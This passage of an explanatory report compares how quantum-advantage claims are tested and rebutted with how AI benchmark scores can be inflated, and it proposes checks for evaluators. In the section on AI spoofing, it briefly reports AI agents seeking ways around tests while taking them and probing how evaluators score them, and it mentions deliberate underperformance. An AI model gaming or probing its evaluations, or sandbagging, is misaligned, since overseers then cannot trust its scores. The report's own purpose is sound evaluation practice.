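Two models can also get the same benchmark scores even though one is much better at real work. For example, two models might tie on an index of several benchmarks, but an employer who gave both the same assignments and graded the results by hand could score one at 80 percent and the other at 60.

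The gap limits what the index can predict. Anyone using only the index would expect both models to get the same real-work score. The best single guess, 70 percent, is 10 points too low for one and 10 points too high for the other. The same reasoning applies to a developer's claim that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one because their benchmark scores match.

### Calibrating a benchmark

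An evaluator can check how far to trust an easier test by also running the more demanding one wherever both are feasible, as Google did with its elided circuits.

Suppose an evaluator has tested six past models on a quick hacking benchmark and in a controlled trial with a practice network, like the registered test described earlier. The benchmark predicts each model's uplift in the trial, and the worst prediction is 9 points too low. If an uplift of 20 points calls for stricter safeguards, a prediction of 11 should trigger a full trial, because the true figure could already be 20. Google's "alert thresholds" for its models serve a similar purpose, and outsiders could judge them better if Google published this kind of comparison.

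With 60 people in each group, the trial's margin of error was about 14 points, so a 9-point miss might be due to chance. Six models are also few enough that some formula will fit them all. A fairer test is to write down the prediction for a seventh model before its trial begins.

A calibration is least reliable for new, stronger models, which matter most, because they lie outside the range of the old ones. USTC's error model had the same problem at 83 qubits. Benchmarks also have a ceiling: once models answer nearly every question correctly, as Anthropic's do on most of its quick biology tests, the score can't rise much further however much the models improve. A benchmark at its ceiling can therefore make a model look safer than it is, whereas XEB overstates a device's performance past its noise threshold.

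Several proxies give better evidence than one if they could fail for different reasons. Two sets of exam questions written from the same textbooks are effectively one test. An exam, an agent task and a small laboratory trial come closer to Hangleiter's crossing lines. Evaluators should report each result as well as the average, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did in Google's patch circuits.

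Developers could also publish their raw test output, as Google did, or at least keep a complete record of what a model did in each test, so that others can grade it again when they have a better method. For now, a better method probably includes human graders, because models tend to favour their own output when grading.

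## Testing whether a high score can be reached without the ability

Spoofing a benchmark means getting a high score without having the ability it is meant to test. A benchmark can track an ability well in ordinary use and still be easy to spoof. Trying to spoof it is an easy way to check how strong its scores are as evidence. If a program that obviously lacks the ability can reach a certain score, that score alone is no evidence of the ability.

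Critics have tried to score well on both of the main sampling tasks in quantum computing without being able to perform them. The score for random circuits has held up so far, but imitations have repeatedly passed the tests for boson sampling.

### Splitting a random circuit in two

Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*, wrote a program that aims for a high XEB without simulating the whole circuit. It exploits the fact that XEB gives credit when only half of a chip is right. For Google's 53-qubit circuits it works in four steps:

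1. Remove the two-qubit gates that connect the two halves of the chip. Each half has at most about 27 qubits, whose amplitudes take up only 1 GiB of memory.
2. Put complete noise where the missing gates were, which makes the score vary less from circuit to circuit.
3. Calculate the probability of every string that each half can produce, and keep only the most likely ones.
4. Join strings from the two halves and output the results.

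The selection in step 3 makes a big difference to the score. The most likely of 2^27 strings is about 19 times as likely as a typical one, while the strings from a perfect device are on average twice as likely. The split circuit only faintly resembles the real one, but choosing its most likely strings amplifies the resemblance. A quantum computer can't make this selection because it outputs strings without their probabilities. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 simulation of Sycamore relied on the same kind of selection.

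| Experiment | Device's score | Program's score | Program's share of device's score | Program's time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 53 qubits | 0.224% | 0.0185% | 8.3% | 0.6 seconds |
| USTC, 56 qubits | 0.066% | 0.0082% | 12.4% | 0.6 seconds |
| USTC, 60 qubits | 0.037% | 0.0008% | 2.1% | 1.5 seconds |

The program scored lower than all of the devices and far below the 0.1 percent threshold that Google had set in 2019. But it came surprisingly close for a program that ran for only a second, and it scales better than a noisy device. Every additional qubit brings more errors, so a device's score falls with the number of both qubits and layers, while the program's score falls mainly with the number of layers.

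The gap between the program and the devices is narrow. Hangleiter reports that for circuits like Google's and USTC's, the program loses 33 to 39 percent of its score with each layer, and the devices lose 18 to 33 percent. A loss of 35 percent per layer leaves a score of 0.018 percent after 20 layers, and a loss of 26 percent leaves 0.24 percent. These scores are close to the two results for Google's chip. If Google had doubled the number of qubits without reducing the error rate, the device would have lost about 45 percent per layer, and the program would have scored higher.

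Google did reduce its error rates. *Phase transition in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023) calculates an upper limit on what this kind of spoofing could score on Google's 70-qubit experiment, and the limit is well below the device's score. It also explains that cutting the circuit into more pieces wouldn't help much, because the gains from selecting strings would multiply but the pieces would resemble the real circuit less. The limit applies only to programs that split the circuit and select strings, so a different kind of program might still do better.

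A mathematical proof offers the benchmark broader protection, but only if its assumption holds. *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (Aaronson and Gunn, 2019) proved that spoofing XEB is hard if it is also hard to estimate the probability of one particular output string even slightly better than by always guessing 1 divided by the number of strings. Gao and colleagues then refuted a modified version of this assumption, though the proof is still valid.

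Gao and colleagues think XEB isn't enough on its own to prove that no classical program produced the output. But they don't conclude that the experiments failed, and they expect XEB to overstate the fidelity of the recent ones by only a few percent, as long as errors occur independently.

### Imitating boson sampling

Gaussian boson sampling uses squeezed light, which has less random fluctuation than ordinary light in one respect and more in another. The light leaves the beam splitters through many outputs, called modes, which can be separate paths or separate moments in time. The task is to produce patterns of detected photons with the right probabilities. Calculating the probability of one pattern exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of photons in it.

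USTC's 2020 boson sampling experiment, Jiuzhang, had 100 modes and detected up to 76 photons at once. The maximum rose to 113 photons in Jiuzhang 2.0, 219 in Xanadu's Borealis and 255 in Jiuzhang 3.0. Boson sampling has no single accepted score like XEB, so the teams compared various statistics of their data with those expected from an ideal device and from simpler models.

One weakness of boson sampling is that even a small group of modes carries a lot of information, whereas any few qubits in a random circuit look like coin flips. Some modes click more often than others and some pairs tend to click together, and a classical computer can quickly work out how often.

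In *Efficient approximation of experimental Gaussian boson sampling* (2021), Villalonga, Niu and their Google colleagues built imitations from these simple statistics. One of their programs generated millions of patterns per minute on one workstation, with approximately the right frequencies for single modes and pairs. On groups of up to 14 modes, for which the team could calculate the ideal probabilities, the imitations were closer to the ideal than the data from Jiuzhang 1.0 and 2.0. Matching the pairs was essential, since *Simulating Gaussian boson sampling quantum computers* (2023) reports that an imitation matching only single modes always did worse than the experiment.

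A good counterargument is that the devices' data followed the ideal correlations among groups of up to six modes, while the imitations lost these correlations in groups slightly larger than those they were built to match. Jiuzhang still did worse overall because correlations among many modes are tiny, and it got the stronger correlations among fewer modes slightly wrong. Which sampler is "closer" therefore depends on whether the test gives more weight to accuracy on simple statistics or to the presence of complex ones. Google also had an interest in the result, because its own claims rely on random circuits, which this method can't imitate.

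### Removing the classical part of the light

Oh, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Classical algorithm for simulating experimental Gaussian boson sampling*, found a more serious problem. When squeezed light loses photons, it becomes more like ordinary light, which is easy to simulate. They showed how to separate the remaining light into a small, purely quantum part and a classical part that amounts to random shifts. For a single mode,

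> e^(−2s) = η e^(−2r) + 1 − η

where r is the strength of the original squeezing, η is the fraction of photons that survive, and s is the squeezing of the quantum part. Light with squeezing r contains sinh²(r) photons on average.

In its largest experiment, Borealis had r of about 1 and η of about 0.36. Each input starts with 1.38 photons on average, and 0.50 survive. The formula gives s ≈ 0.19, so the quantum part contains only 0.035 photons, or 7 percent of the survivors. Infinitely strong squeezing would raise the 0.035 to only 0.051. For the whole experiment, Oh and colleagues calculated that, on average, about 11 of the 148 detected photons were quantum.

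Their program uses a tensor network to simulate the quantum part, then adds the random shifts, which require little computation. Building the network for the most demanding experiment took about 10 minutes, on top of the 62 minutes of sampling that led LaRose to call the photonic claims weakly refuted. On the benchmarks that the teams had used to claim an advantage, the program's samples were closer to the ideal than the experimental data were. Unlike an imitation based on pairs, the program can be made more accurate with larger tables in its network.

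### Jiuzhang 4.0 and its rivals

Oh and colleagues had advised experimenters to lose fewer photons and use more squeezed inputs, and USTC's next machine, Jiuzhang 4.0, did both. *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 1,024 inputs, 8,176 modes and an overall efficiency of 51 percent, compared with 32 percent for Borealis. Its quantum part contains up to 113.5 photons. The running time of Oh and colleagues' method includes a factor that doubles with every two quantum photons, so going from 11 to 113.5 makes that factor about 3 × 10^15 times larger.

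The team estimated that this method would need more than 10^42 years on the El Capitan supercomputer to produce a sample that Jiuzhang 4.0 produces in 25.6 microseconds. USTC's *Chinese scientists develop "Jiuzhang 4.0," setting new world record in quantum computing* (2026) gives the resulting speed-up of 10^54 but omits that it applies to a particular method. The estimate also extrapolates the necessary table size from smaller cases, so it has the same weaknesses as Google's estimate of 10,000 years.

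The experimenters also offered better evidence by naming seven rival explanations for their data and testing each one. Three involved simpler light: thermal light, photons that don't interfere with one another, and "squashed" light, the closest classical substitute for squeezed light after losses. The other four were programs, including a version of Villalonga and colleagues' imitation and Oh and colleagues' simulation.

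The team tested each rival differently. For squashed light, they analyzed part of the machine at a time and found that the observed patterns were more likely under the intended model than under the rival, by a margin that grew as the part got larger. For Oh and colleagues' program, they ran a smaller experiment with 64 inputs and measured the error in the pair correlations, on a scale where 1 means ignoring the quantum part completely. The program's error was 0.34 with the largest tables they tried, and the device's error was 0.02.

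This is a good model for other fields, because readers can see exactly which alternatives the data exclude. But the data exclude only the alternatives that were tested. The first Jiuzhang teams had also rejected several simple models, and an imitation they hadn't considered then outperformed their experiments.

In *Gaussian boson sampling*, Goodman, Dellios and colleagues (2026) also wrote a program to imitate the experiments. It starts with random numbers that have the right averages but aren't possible detector readings. It moves them to nearby values that are possible, then repeatedly corrects the averages and pair correlations disturbed by the move. Judged by the worst result on 23 common statistics, its samples were closer to the ideal than those from every experiment too large to simulate exactly, including Jiuzhang 4.0.

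For an experiment the size of Jiuzhang 4.0, the program takes about 30 milliseconds per sample on 18 processor cores. That is roughly 1,200 times slower than the device, but about 21,000 cores could match its speed if the work divides evenly.

Goodman and colleagues say that their results don't show that the experiments are easy to simulate classically. A device whose beam splitters differ slightly from their published description would fail these tests even if its output were impossible to simulate. The two teams also use different targets. Liu, Su and colleagues include the imperfect match between their photons in their target model, while Goodman and colleagues treat it as an error, which counts against the device. A fairer comparison would use both targets.

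A recent theorem makes it harder to rule out classical simulation by building larger machines. The Jiuzhang team had argued that Oh and colleagues' method stops being efficient if a machine grows while losing the same fraction of its photons. *Boson sampling is fragile to loss* (Lim, 2026) proves that another classical method remains efficient at any fixed loss rate, however small, when the optical network is completely random. The theorem doesn't directly apply to Jiuzhang 4.0, whose network is structured, and a method that is efficient in this sense may still be far too slow in practice.

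Hangleiter counts Jiuzhang 4.0 as the only boson sampling experiment that nobody has simulated. That is probably right if simulation means reproducing the full distribution. But a classical program now does better than the device on the usual statistical tests, so passing those tests is no longer good evidence of an advantage.

### How AI models can score without the ability

An AI model can spoof a test without anyone intending it to. The simplest way is contamination, where the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out.

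New questions of the same kind can reveal whether a model reached a high score by recalling answers. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of the published questions correctly but only 55 percent of equally difficult new ones. If 55 percent is its true ability, then for every 100 published questions, it must be recalling answers to 25 of the 45 it couldn't otherwise solve. To check that the two sets are equally difficult, an evaluator can give both to an older model trained before either existed. If they are, that model should score about the same on both.

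A faulty grader can also make a model look more capable than it is by accepting wrong answers, or less capable by rejecting correct ones. Rejecting correct answers is the more dangerous fault when a developer claims that a model *lacks* an ability, even if the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from public projects, and automated tests check whether a model's repair works. The original repairs are public, so they can easily end up in a model's training data. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had been trained on some of the problems and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

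These faults push the score in opposite directions, but they don't simply cancel. Suppose 10 of 100 problems have tests that reject any solution without the original repair's function names. A model that can solve 80 percent of the problems unaided would score about 72. A model that has memorised the original repairs can pass even the faulty tests, because it reproduces the names. A score well above 90 would therefore suggest memorisation more than skill.

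A similar warning sign appeared in boson sampling. On one Jiuzhang 2.0 dataset, Goodman and colleagues found that a version of Villalonga and colleagues' imitation program matched the ideal statistics more closely than a perfect device would. The program had constructed its samples to fit those statistics, whereas real random samples fluctuate around them.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

A developer can also gain an advantage by seeing a test beforehand. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. In January 2025 the public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

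Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and acknowledged it should have been more open about its arrangement with OpenAI. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10 percent of the problems. This result doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the model, the computing time and the set of problems all differed from those in the original announcement.

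Access to the test questions can inflate a score even if the developer never trains on them. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a model on 300 questions, and each has a true success rate of 20 percent. Reporting only the best result could raise the score by 3 or 4 points through luck alone. The developer could also adjust its prompts and tools to suit those questions.

The best protection is a set of questions that the developer has never seen and the evaluator uses only after the model is final. Quantum researchers get similar protection when they choose the measurement basis only after the machine has prepared its state.

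AI agents can also look for a way around a test while taking it, and some have tried to find out how evaluators were scoring them.

### Spoofing checks for an AI evaluation

An outsider can ask for these checks before relying on a score:

1. Run the test on something that lacks the ability, such as a program that guesses or a model that sees the answer choices without the questions. Publish its score next to the model's. If guessing should give 25 percent and the model without the questions gets 40, the choices are giving answers away.
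2. Write new questions after the model's training data ends, and give the old and new sets to both this model and an earlier one.
3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as names, numbers or the order of the choices. A model that relies on memory will often fail the altered version.
4. Disclose who paid for the test, who owns it and who has seen the questions or answers. Keep some questions from the developer entirely, and report that score separately.
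5. Ask how many versions of the model and its tools the developer tried on the same questions, and get all the scores.
6. Have people read a random sample of both passes and failures. If they find no false passes among 60, the true rate is probably below 5 percent. Failures need a sample of their own, especially if the developer claims that the model is safe.
7. Keep the answers and grading software where the model can't reach them, and check the record of what it did during the test.
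8. List the other explanations for a high score and say in advance what result would rule out each one. Then pay someone outside the developer to find an explanation that isn't on the list.

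## Judging rebuttals that cover only part of a claim

An alternative explanation or a faster method rarely accounts for everything the claimant reported. A typical reply to a quantum advantage claim reproduces some of the results at some problem sizes, and the claimant then lists what it didn't reproduce. An outsider has to compare the reply with the claim part by part to decide whether it overturns the claim, narrows it or fails to address it.

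### IBM's 127-qubit simulation

In June 2023 IBM used its 127-qubit Eagle chip to simulate a lattice of tiny magnets. Each step of the circuit turned every qubit by a fixed angle and then let each pair of neighbours interact. The longest runs had 20 steps and 2,880 two-qubit gates. IBM's team ran the circuits with extra noise and extrapolated back to what a noiseless chip would give. They reported averages, such as the average orientation of one qubit or the average product of the readings of 17 qubits. According to *Quantum Advantage*, they couldn't calculate exact values to check the 17-qubit product against, so they used tensor networks.

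Within two weeks, *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's Eagle kicked Ising experiment* (Tindall, Fishman and colleagues, 2023) reported values significantly more accurate than the Eagle chip's. Begušić and Chan at Caltech ran a different method on a single laptop core.

The task was easier than it looked because most of the gates had little or no effect on the measured quantities. To calculate the average reading of one qubit, a program runs the circuit forward, inserts the measurement, and runs the circuit backward. Any gate that can't influence the measured qubit cancels with its inverse in the backward run. The gates that remain form the qubit's causal cone.

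On IBM's chip each qubit has at most three neighbours, so the cone of gates and qubits that can affect a reading grows slowly. Counting back from the last step, it includes at most 3, 6, 12, 18 and 30 two-qubit gates per step. Over five steps, the reading depends on at most 69 of the 720 two-qubit gates and 31 of the 127 qubits.

After 20 steps the cone reaches nearly the whole chip, so exact cancellation no longer helps much. But distant gates still had little effect on the averages, so one group needed to simulate only 30 qubits. Tindall and colleagues used belief propagation, in which each table in a tensor network receives a short summary of the rest of the network from each neighbour. The method treats these summaries as independent, which is exact on a network without loops and a good approximation when the loops are long. The chip's layout therefore helped too, because its shortest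 loop passes through 12 qubits.

These replies left very little support for a claim of quantum advantage, because they computed the same quantities for the same circuits more accurately. *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's largest quantum processors* (Patra, 2023) extended the simulation to 433 and 1,121 qubits. IBM's own claim was narrower. It had reported accurate values at a scale beyond "brute-force" calculation, which means handling the full state exactly. The replies used approximations, so they didn't contradict that claim, but they showed that brute force wasn't needed to get the values.

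### What D-Wave claimed

D-Wave builds annealers, quantum computers that change the state of their qubits continuously instead of through a sequence of gates. Its 2025 claim concerns spin glasses, materials with a random mix of neighbouring magnets that tend to point the same way and neighbouring magnets that tend to point in opposite ways. The annealer starts with a strong sideways magnetic field on every qubit. Over 7 to 40 nanoseconds, it turns the field down and the couplings between the qubits up, then reads each qubit as up or down. Repeating this many times gives a sample of the possible final states.

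D-Wave's *Beyond Classical* announced in March 2025 that the annealer had performed the most complex of these simulations in minutes, with an accuracy that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years to match. Scientific American reported that the company's share price rose 10 percent that day.

The estimate applies to one classical method. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, the preprint of D-Wave's *Science* paper, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) simulated small spin glasses with a tensor network whose tables form a chain. The table size needed to match the annealer's accuracy grew exponentially with the cross-section of the lattice, and they extrapolated this growth to larger lattices. They had also tried tensor networks shaped like the lattice and neural networks, but dropped both because they failed on modest two-dimensional problems.

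The accuracy measure compares how strongly each pair of qubits tends to agree with the correct value for that pair:

> error = √( sum of (measured − correct)² ÷ sum of correct² )

A perfect simulation scores 0, and a program that reports no correlation for any pair scores 1.

Correct values were available only for small lattices. For larger ones, King and colleagues checked that the annealer's output changed with size and speed as theory predicts. One of these checks used the Binder cumulant, which requires correlations among groups of four qubits, not just pairs.

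### The replies to D-Wave

Tindall and other researchers at the Flatiron Institute in New York posted a reply the same month. *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* returns to the lattice-shaped networks that D-Wave's team had dropped. It uses plain belief propagation while the simulated magnets evolve and corrects for loops only at the end. Plain belief propagation takes little enough computation to allow much larger tables. On an 8 × 8 square lattice wrapped into a cylinder, the method's errors were well below those of D-Wave's own lattice-shaped simulation and also below the annealer's. It was more accurate than the annealer on small diamond lattices and about as accurate on small cubic ones.

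In *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, Mauron and Carleo (2025) instead adjusted the parameters of a formula for the quantum state as it evolved. They simulated diamond lattices of up to 128 qubits with errors below 7 percent.

In April 2025 King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) answered both papers in a *Comment on* the Flatiron preprint. They praised the new methods but listed what the preprint had left out:

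- **Layout.** The preprint didn't attempt the biclique, a layout in which every qubit in one group connects to every qubit in another.
- **Size.** Its three-dimensional simulations stopped at 54 qubits, compared with 567 on the annealer.
- **Time.** It stopped at 20 nanoseconds, while the annealer's runs went up to 40.
- **Couplings.** It used only "high-precision" couplings, which take many values between −1 and 1. "Low-precision" couplings are all either −1 or 1, so they are stronger on average and correlations spread faster.
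- **Output.** It calculated correlations between pairs, but not the four-qubit quantities or samples of the full state.

The last gap is large because a 567-qubit lattice has about 160,000 pairs of qubits but 4.3 billion groups of four. The preprint's method took 15.5 processor-seconds per pair on a 50-qubit lattice. At that rate, computing all the groups of four in one 567-qubit lattice would take about 2,100 processor-years, and D-Wave's team had averaged over at least 300 lattices. King and colleagues concede that a faster method, such as sampling, may exist.

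### Filling in a coverage table

A coverage table lists the parts of a claim as rows and the replies as columns. The rows should come from the claim as first published, including its sizes, times and outputs, so that neither side can add or drop parts later. D-Wave's team extended its cubic simulations from 432 to 3,367 qubits after the Flatiron preprint appeared. Because that extension is a new claim, it doesn't belong in the table for the original.

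| Part of D-Wave's claim | Flatiron preprint, March 2025 | Flatiron in *Science*, May 2026 | Mauron and Carleo, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, up to 324 qubits | Covered | Covered | No |
| Diamond lattice, up to 567 qubits | Up to 50 | Up to 900 | Up to 128 |
| Cubic lattice of paired qubits, up to 432 | Up to 54 | Up to 54 | No |
| Biclique, up to 96 qubits | No | No | No |
| Low-precision couplings | No | No | No |
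| Times up to 40 nanoseconds | Up to 20 | Up to 20 | 7 |
| Four-qubit quantities and full samples | Pairs only | Pairs only | Pairs and energies |

The *Science* version closed one gap, the size of the diamond lattice. Nobody has exact answers for 900 qubits, so the Flatiron team used indirect checks. The information lost at each step and the size of the loop corrections both levelled off at around 100 qubits, which suggests that simulations of larger lattices are no less accurate. On a 192-qubit lattice, increasing the table size and correcting for longer loops changed the results by only about 2 percent. These checks used times shorter than 20 nanoseconds, so the "900" and the "20" in the table don't describe the same simulation. A table with one row per feature can hide this, so readers should check which combinations of features were simulated together.

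The first row matters least. King and colleagues say they deliberately never claimed that two-dimensional lattices were beyond the reach of classical computers. The Flatiron team's most thorough results therefore do not address the claim, although they do show that D-Wave's team had underestimated lattice-shaped tensor networks.

"No" can mean that a method failed or that nobody tried it, so D-Wave's team tried the Flatiron method on some of the missing cases. In *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025) found that the method's errors rose steeply with longer times and low-precision couplings, and that in the hardest cases it did worse than random sampling.

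They had no exact answers for 128-qubit cubic lattices, so they used the annealer as the reference. If two methods make unrelated errors, the squares of those errors add up to the square of the difference between the methods' results. For example, if the annealer's error is 0.10 and the two methods differ by 0.26, the classical error is √(0.26² − 0.10²), or 0.24. By this measure, the classical error grew with lattice size for low-precision couplings and stayed flat for the high-precision ones at 20 nanoseconds. The Flatiron team had predicted that the error would fall, and the *Science* version repeats the prediction.

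This is useful evidence, but the calculation assumes that the annealer stays accurate at sizes nobody can check, which is part of what D-Wave has to prove. D-Wave also ran the rival's method itself, with fairly small tables, and had little reason to improve it.

The 2026 replies by Sels and Wiersema, described at the start, partly fill the biclique row. Sels's reply covers the large-scale statistics, and Wiersema's covers selected cases below the largest sizes.

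### Overturned, narrowed or missed

Whether a partial rebuttal succeeds depends on whether the claim is about every item on a list or at least one. If a company claims that *every* problem on a list is beyond classical computers, a rival can refute the claim by solving one of them on a classical computer. If the company claims only that *at least one* is, the rival has to solve them all. Similarly, one documented attack refutes an AI developer's claim that its model can't carry out any of ten kinds of attack, but if the developer claims that the model can carry out at least one, critics have to explain away the evidence for all ten.

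D-Wave made claims of different scope. In its announcement, the company said the "most complex" simulation would take a classical computer nearly a million years, which a rival could rebut by running that one simulation classically. But it also quoted an executive who said that no classical computer could recreate the "entire suite" of results. This second claim is much easier to defend, because refuting it requires reproducing every result.

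Both sides overstated the outcome in May 2026. In *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions*, the Simons Foundation, which runs the Flatiron Institute, says that the researchers could solve the problem on a laptop, but doesn't mention the biclique or the low-precision couplings. Five days later, D-Wave (2026) answered that its result "stands". It argued that only a reproduction of the full scope would overturn the result, and repeated the 2025 complaint that the largest three-dimensional simulations were missing. By then this was still true of the cubic lattice but not of the diamond lattice.

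The fairest verdict on D-Wave's claim is "narrowed." Classical computers can now calculate pair correlations on large diamond lattices with high-precision couplings, at least for short times. D-Wave's best remaining cases are large cubic and biclique problems with low-precision couplings and long times. If D-Wave named one of these as the test and specified the output and accuracy required, a single reply could settle it.

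### Q-CTRL's 3,000-fold speedup

In May 2026 the company Q-CTRL used an IBM chip to simulate electrons hopping along a chain of 60 sites, with two qubits per site. *Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models* (Hartnett, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chip took 166 seconds. From its output, the team calculated the average occupation of each of 120 positions and the correlation between every pair, a total of 7,260 quantities at each point in time. ITensor, a widely used tensor-network package, took more than 160 hours on 32 virtual processor cores, which gave the 3,000-fold speedup.

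The chip and the classical simulation agreed to within about 1 percent until time 5.2, in the model's units. After that they diverged, and Q-CTRL couldn't tell which was right.

In June, *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics* (Rausch, Singh and colleagues, 2026) settled that question in the chip's favour. Its program ran on GPUs and exploited a symmetry of the model that Q-CTRL's simulation hadn't used. It agreed with the chip up to time 6 when it used tables up to 15 times larger than Q-CTRL's. With tables of about the same size as Q-CTRL's, it finished in 100 minutes, which cut the chip's speedup to 36-fold. The reply therefore confirmed that the chip had done the task, but greatly weakened the claim about its classical rivals.

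Even the factor of 36 depends on the accuracy required. The 100-minute run, like Q-CTRL's, was unreliable at late times. A run that was accurate throughout took 4 hours and 6 minutes on one GPU, 89 times as long as the chip.

In August a Caltech group rebutted most of what was left of the claim. Ouyang, Chi and Chan (2026), in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation…'*, calculated the 7,260 quantities without constructing the full quantum state. They contracted the network along the chain instead of forward in time, which needed tables of size 32, compared with Q-CTRL's 4,096. They also reused most of the work from one quantity to the next.

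| Classical simulation | Hardware | Time | Compared with 166 seconds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-CTRL, with ITensor | 32 virtual cores | Over 160 hours | Over 3,000 times as long | Full state |
| Q-CTRL, with the package TeNPy | 32 virtual cores | 23 hours | 500 times | Full state |
| Rausch and colleagues | 1 GPU | 100 minutes | 36 times | Full state |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1 GPU | 54 minutes | 20 times | All pair correlations |
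| Ouyang and colleagues | 120 GPUs | 161 seconds (estimated) | About equal | All 7,260 quantities |

The last row is an estimate because the Caltech group timed only four of the 120 jobs, including the longest, and assumed that all 120 would run in parallel. That assumption is much safer than most in this field because the jobs don't depend on each other. The GPU time would cost about $30. The chip's 166 seconds don't include the extra runs Q-CTRL used to correct errors, which bring the total to 265 seconds.

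Whether this overturns the claim depends on which output Q-CTRL promised. The chip's samples can also be used to estimate correlations among three or more positions, which the Caltech calculation doesn't provide. But Q-CTRL reported single positions and pairs, and the chip no longer has an advantage for those. In a revised version of their paper, Hartnett and colleagues accept the 36-fold figure and compare the chip with "widely-used and publicly-available" software. That comparison is still correct, and a faster program can't refute it, because the claim no longer covers the best classical method.

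### Apple's puzzles

A 2025 dispute shows how the table applies to AI. That June, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The tests used four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models' accuracy fell to zero, and many readers took this as proof that the models couldn't really reason.

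Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. It made three objections: the longest answers exceeded the models' output limit, some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. Lawsen later said the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but that doesn't settle whether the objections were right.

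The output limit can explain only some of the failures. A tower of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, 10 disks need about 10,000 tokens and 13 disks about 82,000. The limit was 64,000 tokens, but the models were already failing at 8 to 10 disks.

In July, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the four tests. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in smaller stages. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when a solution existed.

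| Part of Apple's finding | Lawsen, June 2025 | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 10 disks | Not explained by the output limit | Failure confirmed at about 8 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | Explained by the output limit | Partly explained by the output limit |
| River crossing, 6 or more pairs | Puzzles had no solution | Models solved large solvable versions |
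| The two other puzzles | Not covered | Not covered |

The replies overturned the river-crossing result and narrowed the Tower of Hanoi result, for models that are now long out of date.

Lawsen's third objection changed the task to writing a program. Doing so shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out a thousand moves without a mistake. The objection therefore doesn't rebut a claim about carrying out long sequences of steps, though it is a fair reply to the broader claim that the models couldn't reason. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it would usually be a full rebuttal, because an attacker who needs a thousand correct steps can run the program.

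## Publishing the task and inviting challengers

Challengers had to know exactly what D-Wave, Q-CTRL and Apple had tested before they could answer the companies' claims. In an open challenge, the claimant publishes the task and the results, invites others to do better by any method, and revises the claim if they succeed.

### What Google released in 2019

Google put its circuits and the strings its chip had returned in Dryad, a public data repository. Outsiders used the files in several ways:

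| Information | What outsiders did |
|---|---|
| Circuit descriptions | Simulated the same circuits, eventually faster than the chip |
| Output strings | Calculated exact scores in 2021 and 2022, which roughly confirmed Google's estimates |
| Average error rates | Checked the formula that predicts fidelity |
| Error rates of individual two-qubit gates (not released) | Read them off a figure, and couldn't reproduce Google's predictions |

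With the circuits alone, a challenger can attack the claim about classical computers. Checking what the quantum computer did also requires the strings.

The review *Quantum Technologies* (2026) recommends that experimenters publish their circuits and data, specify the accuracy and fidelity, and keep updating the classical baseline until the final analysis.

### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

The Quantum Advantage Tracker, launched in November 2025, logs claims and replies in one place. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a blog post from early 2026, reports 30 submissions and says researchers can update their results without writing a new paper.

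The Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Submit your quantum advantage candidate* requires submitters to open a public discussion on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They must identify the problem, write at least a page describing their method and result, and give the hardware and running time. For a new problem, they must also supply the circuit files and explain why the problem isn't trivial. They don't have to release their code.

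Independent reviewers then discuss the submission in public and can ask for more classical tests. They put each problem in one of three categories:

- **Active candidates** are problems on which a quantum computer currently appears to challenge the best classical methods.
- **Superseded candidates** once appeared to do so, until classical methods caught up.
- **Baseline benchmarks** are useful reference points, including problems on which classical methods lead.

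An active candidate is therefore an open question rather than a confirmed advantage. If a new classical result undermines the claimed advantage, reviewers can move the problem to "superseded".

One entry in the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* concerns the lowest energy of a cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms. IBM and the Japanese institute RIKEN used a quantum chip together with 76,032 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, and logged ten hours for each. They got −326.913 hartrees (the atomic unit of energy). The tracker also lists a reply from a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who got the same value in 15 minutes on one Apple desktop chip. With 1,536 processor cores and 14 hours, the group reached −327.175, which is better because it is lower.

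Other entries are harder to judge. Several groups calculated a quantity that tracks how information spreads through a quantum system, and the Quantum Advantage Tracker lists their values side by side:

| Method | 49 qubits, 648 gates | 70 qubits, 1,872 gates |
|---|---|---|
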